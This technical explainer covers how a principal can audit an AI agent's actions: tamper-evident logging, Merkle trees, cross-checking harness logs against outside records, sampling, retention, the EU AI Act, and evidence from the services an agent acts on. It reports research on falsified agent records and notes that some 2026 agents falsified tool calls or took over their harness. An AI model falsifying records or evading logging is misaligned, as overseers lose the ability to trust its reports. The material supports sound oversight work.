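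The program that writes the log normally holds the key, so an intruder who takes over the program also gets the key. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits Schneier and Kelsey with a way to limit the damage, in which the program derives a new key after each entry and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over at 15:00 can forge entries from then on, but doesn't have the keys needed to forge those from 14:04.

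### Merkle trees and outside copies

Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving one entry's place in a hash chain of 80 million entries could take 800 MB of data. Their prototype arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree and needed 3 KB.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, is left:

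```
          root
         /    \
       ab      cd
      /  \    /  \
     a    b  c    d
```

To prove that entry 2 is in this log, the log's operator supplies `a` and `cd`. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get `b`, combines it with `a` to get `ab`, combines that with `cd`, and compares the result with the root published earlier. The operator has to supply two hashes for a log of four entries, and one more each time the log doubles in size.

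A similar proof shows that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's entries in the same order. For a log of *n* entries, this proof needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, or 28 for 80 million entries, according to Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*.

Their document describes the best-known use of these trees, which is in public logs of websites' TLS certificates. A site's owner can watch these logs, known as transparency logs, for certificates the owner never requested.

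A dishonest log could show one valid tree to the shop and a different one to the supplier. Laurie and colleagues' protocol doesn't prevent this, so they say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange the roots they receive, or that the log publish its roots where everyone sees the same ones. They also stress that tampering will go undetected unless someone examines the log.

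Instead of running a public log, the shop can send its latest root to an outsider every hour, which is known as anchoring. The outsider could be a timestamping service that signs the root together with the time, a public blockchain, or the shop's accountant. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if an organisation runs its own append-only log, readers still have to trust that organisation. With hourly anchoring, the shop could still rewrite entries made since the last root it sent.

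*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to signed statements of any kind. The signer registers a statement, or only its hash if the content is sensitive, with a transparency service and gets back a receipt. The signer can still sign a false statement, but will find it hard to deny having signed it later.

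### Valid chains with false or missing entries

These methods protect an entry only once the program has calculated its hash. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to the record kept by the coding agent aider, then making aider falsify that record. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs: 14 in which aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never written.

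They also found unintentional gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, prompts for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, tool calls were missing from the records, either for this reason or because an argument was rejected, and nothing in those records showed the omission.

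Reading more carefully doesn't help much. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked models and people which copies someone had changed:

| Reader | Altered copies identified | Clean copies wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The researchers had refined their alterations until a strong model could no longer tell them from the originals when shown both, so cruder forgeries would presumably be easier to notice.

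*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no such check can detect a missing entry. In the shop's case, the agent might have cancelled only B-1042 in October, or it might also have cancelled B-1057, the tyre order, with the harness omitting the entry. The log, its hashes and the roots at the accountant's office would be identical either way. A method that reads only these records must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so it can't reliably show whether the agent cancelled B-1057.

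If the shop has a complete list of approvals, one authentic entry can show that the agent cancelled an order without approval, but no number of entries from the harness alone can show that it never did so.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident log design that anchors agent records on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal.

### Storage that the agent can't rewrite

Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends keeping the log in a separate store and giving the logging program credentials that let it add entries but not read, change or delete them. Reviewers should use a different account, and the agent shouldn't have a tool that reaches the store by another route, such as general access to the database that holds the log.

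The store can add its own arrival time and a running number to each entry. If the harness sends an entry in November but dates it 5 October, that date will not match the arrival time.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves the permission check to a gateway on another machine, where the agent has no credentials. The gateway logs every decision in a hash chain before the tool runs. An administrator of that machine could still rewrite the whole database, and an auditor would detect this only by comparing the chain with an outside copy of the last hash. The log also misses tool calls that bypass the gateway. In Kodathala's tests with two agent programs, the model used the program's built-in tools when they remained available and never contacted the gateway.

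Write-only storage preserves every entry it receives, including false ones. If an agent gains control of the harness or falsifies tool calls in its transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents did in 2026, the storage will prevent anyone from correcting the false version later.

### Comparing two records

The shop is most likely to find a false or missing entry by comparing the harness log with a record the harness didn't write. Suppose the gateway's log for 5 October contains two cancel requests and the harness log contains only one. The owner would then know that something on the agent's machine sent a request about B-1057.

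The two logs have to be compared in both directions. A request in the gateway's log with no matching entry in the harness log suggests that the harness left it out. An entry in the harness log with no matching request at the gateway may mean that the harness made it up, that the tool failed before sending anything, or that the request took another route.

Dai and colleagues tested this method with two observers outside the harness. One logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the other logged each process that started and each file that changed. Short scripts then compared this outside record (the "ledger") with the harness's own. Using rules fixed before the runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also found SWE-agent's missing tool calls.

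Those rules took some work because even two clean records can differ. In an earlier test that allowed only the exceptions planned in advance, the scripts flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of the false alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model. The shop would have the same problem with `tidy_orders.py`, because one command in the harness log corresponds to forty requests at the gateway.

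Two records can also agree on something false if both depend on the same source. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's own record, so the log of model traffic showed the same false pass as that record. The change was detectable from the process log in all 11 runs where the test had failed, because that log contained the test program's real exit code.

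The log writers also need separate controls, because an employee who administers both the harness and the gateway can make their logs match. In the *Hearsay* tests, the two observers used separate database accounts, and the network allowed no traffic except through the logging proxy. As a further check, the model provider's 708 stored copies were all identical to the researchers' own.

The tests covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how many false alarms a busy company would get. Storage needs were moderate. The outside record needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers stored it. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps such a record.

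A mismatch between records also doesn't always show what caused it. Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

### If the operator keeps 1% of traces

Nobody can compare a second record with a trace that the operator has discarded to save money. If the tracing software keeps a random 1% of traces, the trace with the cancellation of B-1057 has a 1% chance of being in the store in March.

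If the same harmful action happens in *n* separate traces, the chance of keeping at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Separate traces with the harmful action | Chance of keeping at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 299 | 95% |

Random sampling is therefore useful for finding recurring problems, such as a slow tool or a frequent error, but likely to miss a single event. Sampling keeps or drops whole traces, so if `tidy_orders.py` wrongly cancels forty orders in one run, the chance of keeping that trace is still 1%. If the owner needs two traces to understand what happened, such as Monday's instruction and Tuesday's scheduled job, the chance of having both is 1 in 10,000.

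Most simple systems decide whether to keep a trace when it starts, which engineers call head sampling. The software chooses at random when it creates the root span and passes the decision along in the flags of the `traceparent` header. This keeps overhead low because the programs don't have to send spans for the other 99% of traces. But at 14:03, nothing distinguishes a harmless run from one that will cancel the wrong order.

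Tail sampling chooses which traces to keep after they have ended. Every program sends all its spans to a collector, which holds them and then applies rules, such as keeping every trace with an error and 1% of the rest. The operator needs enough capacity to produce, send and hold all the spans, and all the spans of one trace have to reach the same collector. The collector also has to stop waiting at some point. An agent may work for an hour, and a queued job may run the next morning, after the collector has already applied its rules.

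Tail sampling also keeps only the traces its rules select. The tyre cancellation took 400 milliseconds and returned 202, so a rule that selects errors or slow requests would not select it. A better rule for agents is to keep every trace in which a tool could have changed something outside the agent's machine, and to sample only read-only traces.

An operator can also keep only a sample of the bulky traces and still log every action. If its agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, a log of the time, tool, arguments and status code, at 1 KB per entry, would take up less than 4 GB a year. Storing 60 KB of content for each call would take up about 219 GB a year.

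### Records that expire too soon

The agent cancelled the tyres on 5 October, and the owner noticed on 20 March. According to Darinor, OpenAI's API keeps data for 30 days by default and keeps none under its zero-retention terms. Under the default, the conversation would have been gone by 4 November. A gateway log with a 90-day limit would have lost the request on 3 January. A six-month log would last until 5 April, which leaves the owner 16 days to find and save the entry.

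Some effects take longer to appear. The weekly standing order for brake cables runs for a year after a single request. An error in the stock count may go unnoticed until the next annual inventory, and a wrong figure in a tax return could go unnoticed for years. A sensible retention period lasts until the last date on which an action is likely to have an effect, plus enough time to notice a problem and investigate it.

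The records also expire on different dates, so the shop may still have its log after the supplier's is gone, or the reverse. Once a dispute begins, the owner should stop automatic deletion at the shop and ask the supplier to do the same.

When a log has expired, a missing entry is weak evidence that something didn't happen. Zhao describes an email whose approval should have been in a server's log, but the operator lost that hour of the log while moving it to new storage. The auditor can't conclude that nobody approved the email, because someone may have approved it without the record surviving. A list of which logs the operator deleted, and when, would at least let the shop's owner tell whether an entry was never logged or is no longer stored.

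The owner must also be able to read the log when it is needed. That requires the decryption keys and probably a note of the harness and log-format versions, which Darinor recommends storing with every entry.

### What full capture exposes

Keeping everything for years would help with disputes like this one, but it would also create a large collection of sensitive data. This is partly why coding agents omit most text from their logs by default. With full capture, the shop's records could contain the key to its supplier account if a script or web request included it. They would also contain the names and addresses of customers whose emails the agent read.

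The log would also record staff activity in detail. Each entry has an employee's email address, and the prompts and approvals show when that person worked, what they asked for, and how long they took to approve an action. Although the log is intended for investigating agents, a manager could use it to compare employees.

**Redaction** removes sensitive text before it reaches the store. Software can recognise keys and card numbers with a standard format, but it may miss a password in the middle of a sentence. Rules that are too broad will also remove "B-1057". The harness should redact an entry before calculating its hash, because removing text afterwards breaks the hash chain.

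**Hashing** replaces a value with its hash. The shop could then check whether an entry concerned B-1057 by hashing that number and comparing the result with the hash in the log. But anyone with a copy of the log could do the same for all 10,000 four-digit order numbers in well under a second. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key is stored elsewhere. The hash of a whole prompt can confirm that a copy is genuine, but if no copy survives, nobody can recover the text from the hash.

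**Restricted access** keeps the content but limits who can read it. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of every event by default and can disclose events one at a time, so the owner could show the supplier only the entry for B-1057. It also makes sense to log every search of the store. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed for the check. The shop would probably need only the time, order number and status code.

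A customer may also ask the shop to delete their data. Deleting a whole entry would break the hash chain. Kodathala's system erases only the entry's encrypted content, so the chain stays intact. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets the log's operator delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that no others were deleted.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

For some AI systems, the law sets a minimum for all this. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Three of its articles deal with the logs of high-risk systems:

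| Article | Who it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, including those that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months |

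Articles 19 and 26 also require the retention period to suit the system's purpose, so it may have to be longer than six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

The duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. One group is stand-alone systems for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk. The shop's purchasing agent probably isn't, so these articles wouldn't require the shop to keep any log.

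None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III systems, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system, or who should write them. Standards may eventually supply some of these details, but the international standard for AI system logging was still a final draft in September 2026. The six-month rule covers only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, so it gives the user of a high-risk agent no right to the logs of the services the agent contacts.

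## Can the principal's own records show what happened inside someone else's system?

Suppose the bicycle shop's harness log, kernel record and gateway log are complete, consistent with one another and unaltered. For the cancellation of order B-1042, they contain the full text of the request, the reply "202 Accepted" and the time of each.

In general, these records still can't show what the supplier's system did. Better probes or longer retention wouldn't change that.

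### Two histories with the same record

The supplier's service has a hidden state, which is everything in its databases and queues at a given moment. Each request changes the state, and the state and the request together determine the reply:

`next state = f(state, request)`

`reply = g(state, request)`

The shop has only the sequence of requests and replies, not the state or the functions `f` and `g`. Other customers, the supplier's staff and its scheduled jobs also change the state.

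Now suppose the supplier has a rule that the shop has never heard of. When a sold-out product comes back into stock, the mail system writes to everyone on that product's waiting list. The cancelled box of brake cables goes back into stock, and what happens next depends on the list:

| | Nobody on the waiting list | 1,000 shops on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Cancel B-1042 | Cancel B-1042 |
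| Reply | 202 Accepted | 202 Accepted |
| Refunds | 1 | 1 |
| Emails | 1 | 1,001 |

The shop has only the top two rows, and they are the same in both cases. Any analysis of them, whether by a script, a language model or an experienced investigator, must therefore give the same answer in both cases. If it reports no mass email, it is wrong when the list is full, and if it reports one, it is wrong when the list is empty. Zhao's proof about missing log entries uses the same reasoning, but here the shop's log isn't missing anything.

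Response times could distinguish the two cases if the supplier sent the emails before replying. With a 202 response, the supplier replies first and does the work later, so the timing can be identical too.

The argument applies only to effects that leave the replies unchanged. If the supplier's reply included the number of notifications sent, the two records would differ and the shop could tell which had happened.

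### Observability in control theory

Control engineers have a similar problem when they can measure only some of a machine's quantities. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept of observability to describe when the measurements are enough. A system is observable if its inputs and outputs over some period determine its internal state. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, defines a state as unobservable if, whatever the inputs, it produces the same outputs as a state of zero.

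For linear systems, there is a simple test. The equations have the same form as the ones above, with matrices in place of the functions:

`x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)`

`y(t) = C x(t)`

Here `x` is the state, `u` the input and `y` the output. Suppose the supplier's state consists of two numbers, the orders it has cancelled for the shop and the emails it has sent. Each cancel request adds 1 to the orders and `b` to the emails. The output contains only the number of cancelled orders. The matrices are then:

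```
A = | 1  0 |     B = | 1 |     C = | 1  0 |
    | 0  1 |         | b |
```

The test for two variables is to put `C` above `CA` and count the independent rows, a number called the rank. The system is observable only if the rank is 2:

```
| C  |  =  | 1  0 |
| CA |     | 1  0 |
```

The second row repeats the first, so the rank is 1 and the system is not observable. Further replies would only add copies of the same row. A supplier that had sent 1,000 emails and one that had sent none would return identical replies, however many times the shop asked. According to Stanford's *Observability and state estimation* (2009), "no signal processing of any kind" can recover the state from the inputs and outputs in such a case.

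The rank test concerns the state at the start, but the shop wants to know `b`, the number of emails that its own request caused. The replies don't reveal that either, because after three requests the count of cancelled orders has risen by three whether `b` is 1 or 1,001. More generally, Kalman (1963) proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part that is both observable and controllable, meaning that the inputs can steer it. Different systems can therefore fit the same data. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed numerous inaccurate stability analyses on descriptions that covered only a system's inputs and outputs and so missed some of its behaviour.

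A hidden quantity can be observable if it affects a later output. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of a particle that swings back and forth while an instrument measures its position but not its velocity. Two readings are normally enough to calculate the velocity, because it determines how far the particle moves between them. But if the time between readings is an exact multiple of half the swing's period, the velocity has no effect on any reading, and the rank drops to 1.

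The supplier's emails could become observable in much the same way. If the supplier blocked any account that triggered more than 500 emails in a day, the shop's next request would fail after a mass email and succeed otherwise. If the block ended at midnight and the agent sent one request each morning, the replies would again be the same whether or not a mass email had gone out.

A real web service isn't linear, so the rank test doesn't apply to it directly, but the argument from two histories doesn't depend on linearity. In both settings, the remedy is to add an output. If the shop received a copy of every email, `C` would gain the row `0 1` and the rank would be 2. A read-back (a later query about the order's state), the supplier's audit log or a signed receipt can also add an output.

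### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes a related argument about computer networks, that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives the example of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message to the target machine. This was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the machine had acted on the message. Only the target application could confirm that, by replying "I did it" or "I didn't".

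They also describe a failure at M.I.T., where several local networks were joined by gateways (here, computers that pass data between networks). The system checked each packet for errors on every hop between gateways, and programmers assumed this made the whole path reliable. But nothing protected the data while a gateway held it in memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to compare their files with old listings by hand.

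To check a file transfer, Saltzer and colleagues recommend that the receiving application read the finished copy from its own disk, calculate a checksum and send it back to be compared with the original file's checksum. The sender can't check the copy alone because it is on the other machine.

Saltzer and colleagues were writing about where to place functions in a network, but their argument also applies to tracing. The shop's kernel can record that the cancel request left the machine, and TLS can ensure that it arrives unaltered. Neither covers the supplier's worker process, which carries out the cancellation. Saltzer and colleagues advise care in identifying the ends. The end for the cancellation is that worker, not the supplier's web server that sent the 202, and the end for the refund is at a bank.

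"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" calls the end-to-end argument a guideline, not an absolute rule. A target machine can guarantee that its application will act on every message it accepts. If the supplier gave that guarantee, a 202 response would be a good reason to expect the cancellation. The shop would still need a further reply to learn whether the application had refused the request.

### When no reply arrives

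Suppose the agent orders a floor pump from the supplier. The harness sends the request, waits 30 seconds, receives nothing and logs a timeout. Several things could have happened:

| What happened | Does the order exist? | If the agent simply orders again |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost the request | No | One pump |
| The request is waiting in the supplier's system | Not yet | Probably two pumps |
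| The supplier created the order, but the reply was lost | Yes | Two pumps |
| The supplier's server crashed partway through | Perhaps | One or two pumps |

The harness log contains the same entry in all four cases. Saltzer and colleagues write that a machine may crash after completing "an unknown amount (perhaps all)" of a transaction.

A kernel record can sometimes show how far the order got. If the connection never opened, the supplier can't have received the order through it. If it opened, the other machine's networking software acknowledges the bytes it receives, but that doesn't show that the ordering program read them. When the traffic goes through a decrypting gateway, the acknowledgement comes from the gateway, so it doesn't even show that the bytes reached the supplier.

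The agent now has to choose between possibly having no pump and possibly having two. The network can't remove a duplicate order, because a repeated order looks like a new message. Only the supplier's application can recognise the duplicate, and it needs some way to tell a retry from a deliberate order for a second pump.

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the receiving system can recognise a retry. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same intended effect as doing it once, as when setting a quantity to one rather than adding one. HTTP's `POST` method, which programs commonly use to create orders, isn't idempotent by default. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard header to make `POST` requests fault-tolerant. *Header for idempotency*, a 2021 mailing-list discussion at the IETF, which sets many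 internet standards, mentions organisations that already used such a header. It also quotes a rule from an early draft that each key must be unique and nobody may reuse it for a request with different content.

For the pump, the exchange could go like this:

1. The harness creates a random key, stores it with the order and sends both.
2. The supplier doesn't have this key on file, so it creates the order and stores the key with its reply.
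3. The reply gets lost, and the harness sends the same order again with the same key.
4. The supplier finds the key, creates nothing, and returns the stored reply.

If the network had lost the original request instead, the supplier wouldn't have the key and would create the order on the retry. Either way the shop gets one pump, so the harness can retry without determining which failure occurred.

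That prevents duplicate orders, provided the supplier supports keys and keeps them long enough. But if every retry times out, the shop still can't tell whether the order exists.

If an agent's harness retries automatically, it can reuse the key, but it may instead report the failure to the model. If the model then calls `place_order` again, the harness may treat this as a new order and create a new key, and the supplier will ship two pumps. The harness could calculate the key from the order's contents, so that identical orders had the same key, but then the supplier would ignore a second order even if the owner wanted another pump.

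A key also doesn't reveal or prevent every side effect. According to MDN, a reference site for web developers, idempotency covers only the effect the client intended, so the server may still do something extra for each request, such as log its time. A badly built service might send the shop an "order received" email on every attempt. MDN adds that nothing stops a server from violating idempotency altogether.

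### How far an effect lies from the reply

Some effects of the cancellation are much easier for the shop to learn about than others:

| Where the effect lies | Example | What the shop's records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the reply | The supplier has accepted the request | The supplier's statement |
| Readable later through the API | The order's new status | Nothing until the shop asks |
| Internal to the supplier | The stock count | Nothing, unless it changes a later reply |
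| Passed on to others | A refund at the payment company, emails in 1,000 inboxes | Nothing, unless someone informs the shop |
| Human reactions | Another shop buys the cables | Nothing, unless the reaction reaches the shop |

Even when the reply states an effect, that statement is only the supplier's account. A bug could make the supplier's program return "cancelled" for an order that the supplier then ships.

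A later reading shows the state at the time of reading. Fielding warns that after a successful request to replace some data, a client may never observe the new version, because another user or the server may change it again before the client reads it. If the owner checks B-1042 the next day and finds it open, the cancellation may have failed, or a supplier employee may have reopened the order.

HTTP is designed to hide what happens inside a server. Fielding's standard defines the interface and leaves the implementation to the server. Suppose the agent sends a `DELETE` request for a customer's address in the supplier's system, and a later query returns "not found". Under the standard, `DELETE` only removes the link between a URL and what it led to, so the server may or may not have destroyed the data.

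HTTP's rules for read-only requests allow hidden changes too. A client isn't accountable for a change it didn't request. In a discussion of the standard, Rose presumes this is because the client can't know what the server is doing. An agent's principal may likewise not be to blame for an unrequested effect, but will often still want to know about it.

The same argument applies when the supplier asks a payment company for the refund. The supplier has its request and the payment company's reply, but the payment company's state is hidden from it. So even full access to the supplier's logs might not show whether the money arrived.

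Human reactions are difficult to trace partly because it is hard to establish what caused them. If another shop buys the returned box of cables, it may have bought them because of the email or been about to order anyway. Even complete records from every computer involved might not settle which.

An effect's distance from the reply has little to do with how serious it is. The 1,000 emails are further away than the order's status but probably matter more. A supplier can bring an effect closer, for instance by including the refund in its reply or letting customers query the stock count.

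### Predicting effects instead of observing them

The owner might object that the shop can know about the emails without observing them. The supplier's documentation could explain the waiting-list rule, or the contract could specify which messages the supplier may send. If the shop knows `b` in the control-theory example, it can multiply `b` by the number of requests to calculate how many emails it caused, even though the email count is unobservable. Stanford's lecture assumes that the system's matrices are known, so the effect of the inputs can be calculated and subtracted.

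This objection is partly correct, because the shop can learn from good documentation about effects that none of its own records contain. But the result is a prediction, only as reliable as the documentation and the supplier's software. An estimator in control theory chooses the state whose predicted outputs best match the measured ones. If the documentation gives `b` as 1 and the real value is 1,001, the predicted replies still match the real ones perfectly, so the shop has no sign of the error.

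Services sometimes differ from their specifications. IETF's *Building Protocols with HTTP* advises against specifying that a `POST` request must return 201, because a real deployment may return something else, for example if a proxy along the way requires a login. The reply would show that difference, but not an undocumented email sent by the service.

A contract gives the shop a claim if the supplier breaks it, while the shop may have no claim if the supplier only departs from its documentation. But even if the supplier has promised not to send such emails, the shop can't complain about the 1,001 messages until it finds out about them.

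Testing can do better than reading the documentation because it can uncover undocumented rules. If the supplier offers a test environment, the shop could put ten of its own email addresses on the waiting list, cancel a test order and count the emails that arrive. The shop controls the inboxes, so it can observe the effect within the test.

Using the test to judge what the real cancellation will do is again a prediction. The test environment may not send real emails or contact the payment company. Its waiting list may be empty when the real one has 1,000 names, and the supplier may change its software after the test. Tests can also miss rare effects, just as a small sample of traces can. If one cancellation in 100 goes wrong, a few dozen tests may well miss the problem, and an agent that then cancels 10,000 real orders will cause about 100 errors.

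The owner could also point out that most of an agent's actions are routine. Cancelling an order for a box of cables usually leads to a refund, an email and a change to the stock count, and investigating every cancellation would waste time. This is probably true of most purchases, and it doesn't contradict the argument from two histories, which shows only that a mass email is possible.

But the confidence comes from experience with the supplier, and the log entry adds nothing to it. Suppose one cancellation in 1,000 triggers a mass email, and every cancel request gets a 202 whether it does or not. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a mass email after reading the log is:

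`P(mass email | 202) = P(202 | mass email) × P(mass email) / P(202) = 1 × 0.001 / 1 = 0.001`

The chance is still one in 1,000. A phone call from a shop that received the email would change it considerably, because that call is much more likely if the emails went out.

People also tend to examine records after something unusual has happened, when the normal rate is a poor guide. And simple actions can have a complicated effect together. Forty ordinary cancellations in nine seconds might set off the supplier's fraud checks, although any one of them alone would not.

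An operator can log predictions separately from observations. The entry for B-1042 could mark the supplier's acceptance as confirmed and the refund and stock change as expected, and cite the version of the documentation that expectation is based on. The agent could then tell the owner that the supplier has accepted the cancellation and that the refund should follow, instead of reporting both as done.

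## How can a principal obtain evidence from the systems an agent has acted on?

The bicycle shop's own records for order B-1042 end with "202 Accepted". To learn whether the supplier then cancelled the order, refunded the money or emailed anyone, the owner needs information from the supplier or from the people affected. The owner can get some of it through the API the agent already uses. The rest depends on extra work by the supplier, and sometimes on help from people the owner doesn't know.

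### Read-back queries

An API that lets a customer cancel an order usually lets the customer look it up too, so a read-back needs no extra help from the supplier. A minute after the cancel request, a program at the shop could ask for B-1042 and receive this:

```json
{
  "id": "B-1042",
  "status": "cancelled",
  "refund": "pending",
  "updated_at": "2026-10-05T14:03:41Z"
}
```

The owner learns that the supplier has cancelled the order but hasn't finished the refund. The reply has no field for the stock count or the waiting-list emails, so those remain unknown.

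The delay depends on how often the program queries the system. With one query a minute, it detects a change 30 seconds late on average. It can also miss a change that someone reverses between two queries. If a supplier employee reopens the order at 14:05:10 and cancels it again at 14:05:40, the queries at 14:05 and 14:06 both return "cancelled". The new `updated_at` time would show that the order had been modified, but not that it had been reopened and cancelled again.

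A query sent too soon after an action can also return an outdated answer, because large services often answer queries from copies of their database that lag slightly behind the original. The reply may be "open" for an order that the supplier has already cancelled. The program should repeat the query before treating the cancellation as failed, and alert a person if the answer doesn't change.

To find out what an action changed, the shop also needs a reading taken before the action. Suppose the shop's supplier account shows a credit of $180 that evening. If nobody read the balance before 14:03, the owner may not be able to tell how much of the credit came from this cancellation.

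The agent can run these queries itself, but then the owner is relying on the agent's report again. A small separate program with a read-only key is safer, because it can't change any orders and it writes its own log.

### Webhooks

To use a webhook, the shop registers a web address with the supplier and chooses events, such as `order.cancelled` and `refund.completed`. When one of them occurs, the supplier's server sends a message to that address. GitHub's *What are audit logs?* suggests webhooks to customers who only want to know when certain events happen, because webhooks can be more efficient than repeatedly querying or searching the audit log.

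For B-1042, the shop would get one message seconds after the cancellation and another when the refund went through. If the refund took three days, a program that checked every minute would need about 4,300 queries to get the same information.

Webhooks can also report events that the shop wouldn't have thought to ask about. If the shop had subscribed to every cancellation on its account, it would have received a message on 5 October about the tyre order, B-1057, and the owner would have had five months to reorder the tyres.

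When no webhook message arrives, the shop can't tell whether nothing happened or the message was lost while its server was down. Some services retry for hours or days, and others give up. Reading back all open orders every night would catch most lost messages. Messages can also arrive twice or in the wrong order, so each one needs an identifier and a time. Anyone who discovers the webhook's address can send it a fake message, so services commonly add a keyed hash that the shop can check.

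The supplier decides which events exist. If it has never defined one for waiting-list emails, the shop can't subscribe to them.

### Service-side audit logs

Many large services let customers read the part of the audit log that concerns their own account. If the supplier did this, the shop might find these entries for 5 October:

| Time | Actor | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07 | owner@bikeshop.example | Requested cancellation of B-1042 |
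| 14:03:41 | Order system | Cancelled B-1042 |
| 14:03:42 | Order system | Requested refund for B-1042 |
| 14:03:43 | Mail system | Sent notice to owner@bikeshop.example |
| 14:04:12 | owner@bikeshop.example | Requested cancellation of B-1057 |

This is much more than the shop's own records contain. The last entry also supports the supplier in the dispute about the tyres, although it doesn't show whether the agent or the owner made the request.

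Amazon, GitHub and Microsoft each document the log of a widely used service in some detail. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes the log for Amazon's cloud platform, and GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise* describes the log for a company's code projects. Microsoft's documentation covers the log for Microsoft 365, its office software.

| | AWS CloudTrail | GitHub | Microsoft 365 |
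|---|---|---|---|
| Events | API calls in the customer's account | Configuration changes, API access, and Git events such as copying code | Audited actions by users and administrators |
| Retention | 90 days by default, or as long as the customer wants in its own storage | 180 days, but 7 days for Git events | 180 days as standard, up to 1 year with Premium, up to 10 years with an add-on |
| Access | Every account gets the 90-day history | Enterprise owners | The customer's organisation, with longer retention for Premium customers |

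AWS typically delivers log files about five minutes after a call but doesn't guarantee this timing. For Microsoft 365, the delay was 30 minutes to 24 hours, according to a 2024 copy of Microsoft's training material. A log that arrives a day later is useful for an investigation but not for stopping an agent that is still cancelling orders.

CloudTrail's default 90-day history covers only management events, such as creating a server. A customer who wants a record of data events, such as an agent deleting a stored file, has to configure CloudTrail to log them beforehand. When an agent clones a private GitHub project, meaning that it downloads a full copy, GitHub keeps the log entry for only seven days, and the project's own history doesn't record the clone. An enterprise can keep these entries longer by streaming the events to its own storage, an option described in GitHub's *Access, capture,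 and consume your audit logs*.

CloudTrail also logs the further calls that AWS services make to carry out a customer's request, which is the kind of record the bicycle shop would like from its supplier. For example, a single request to CloudFormation, AWS's tool for setting up many resources at once, can lead to calls that create servers and databases. The `invokedBy` field identifies the AWS service that made each call. But if a program on one of the new servers then contacts another company's website, CloudTrail doesn't log that, because the program isn't calling AWS's API.

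The AWS, GitHub and Microsoft logs each cover the customer's own account. AWS describes a record of events "in your AWS account", GitHub lists activities that "affect your enterprise", and Microsoft stores records "for your organization". If an agent files false bug reports in another company's GitHub projects, that company's enterprise owners can search its log for them, but the agent's principal can't.

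The shop's part of the supplier's log would likewise leave out the 1,000 waiting-list emails, because they went to other customers. The supplier has good reason not to tell one shop which others want brake cables, but it could add an entry such as "sent restock notice to 1,000 recipients". The owner would then learn about the mass email without learning who received it.

### Signed receipts

The supplier can still edit its audit log, and if the shop rents its agent from a software company, that company may be the only one with access to the log. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the receiving service signs a receipt that only the principal can read. For the cancellation, it would work like this:

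1. The agent's access token contains the shop's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed the token, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The supplier checks the token and handles the cancel request.
3. It creates a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the request and the reply.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the shop's key, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public transparency log.
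5. The shop searches that log for its token's hash, checks the supplier's signature and decrypts the receipt.

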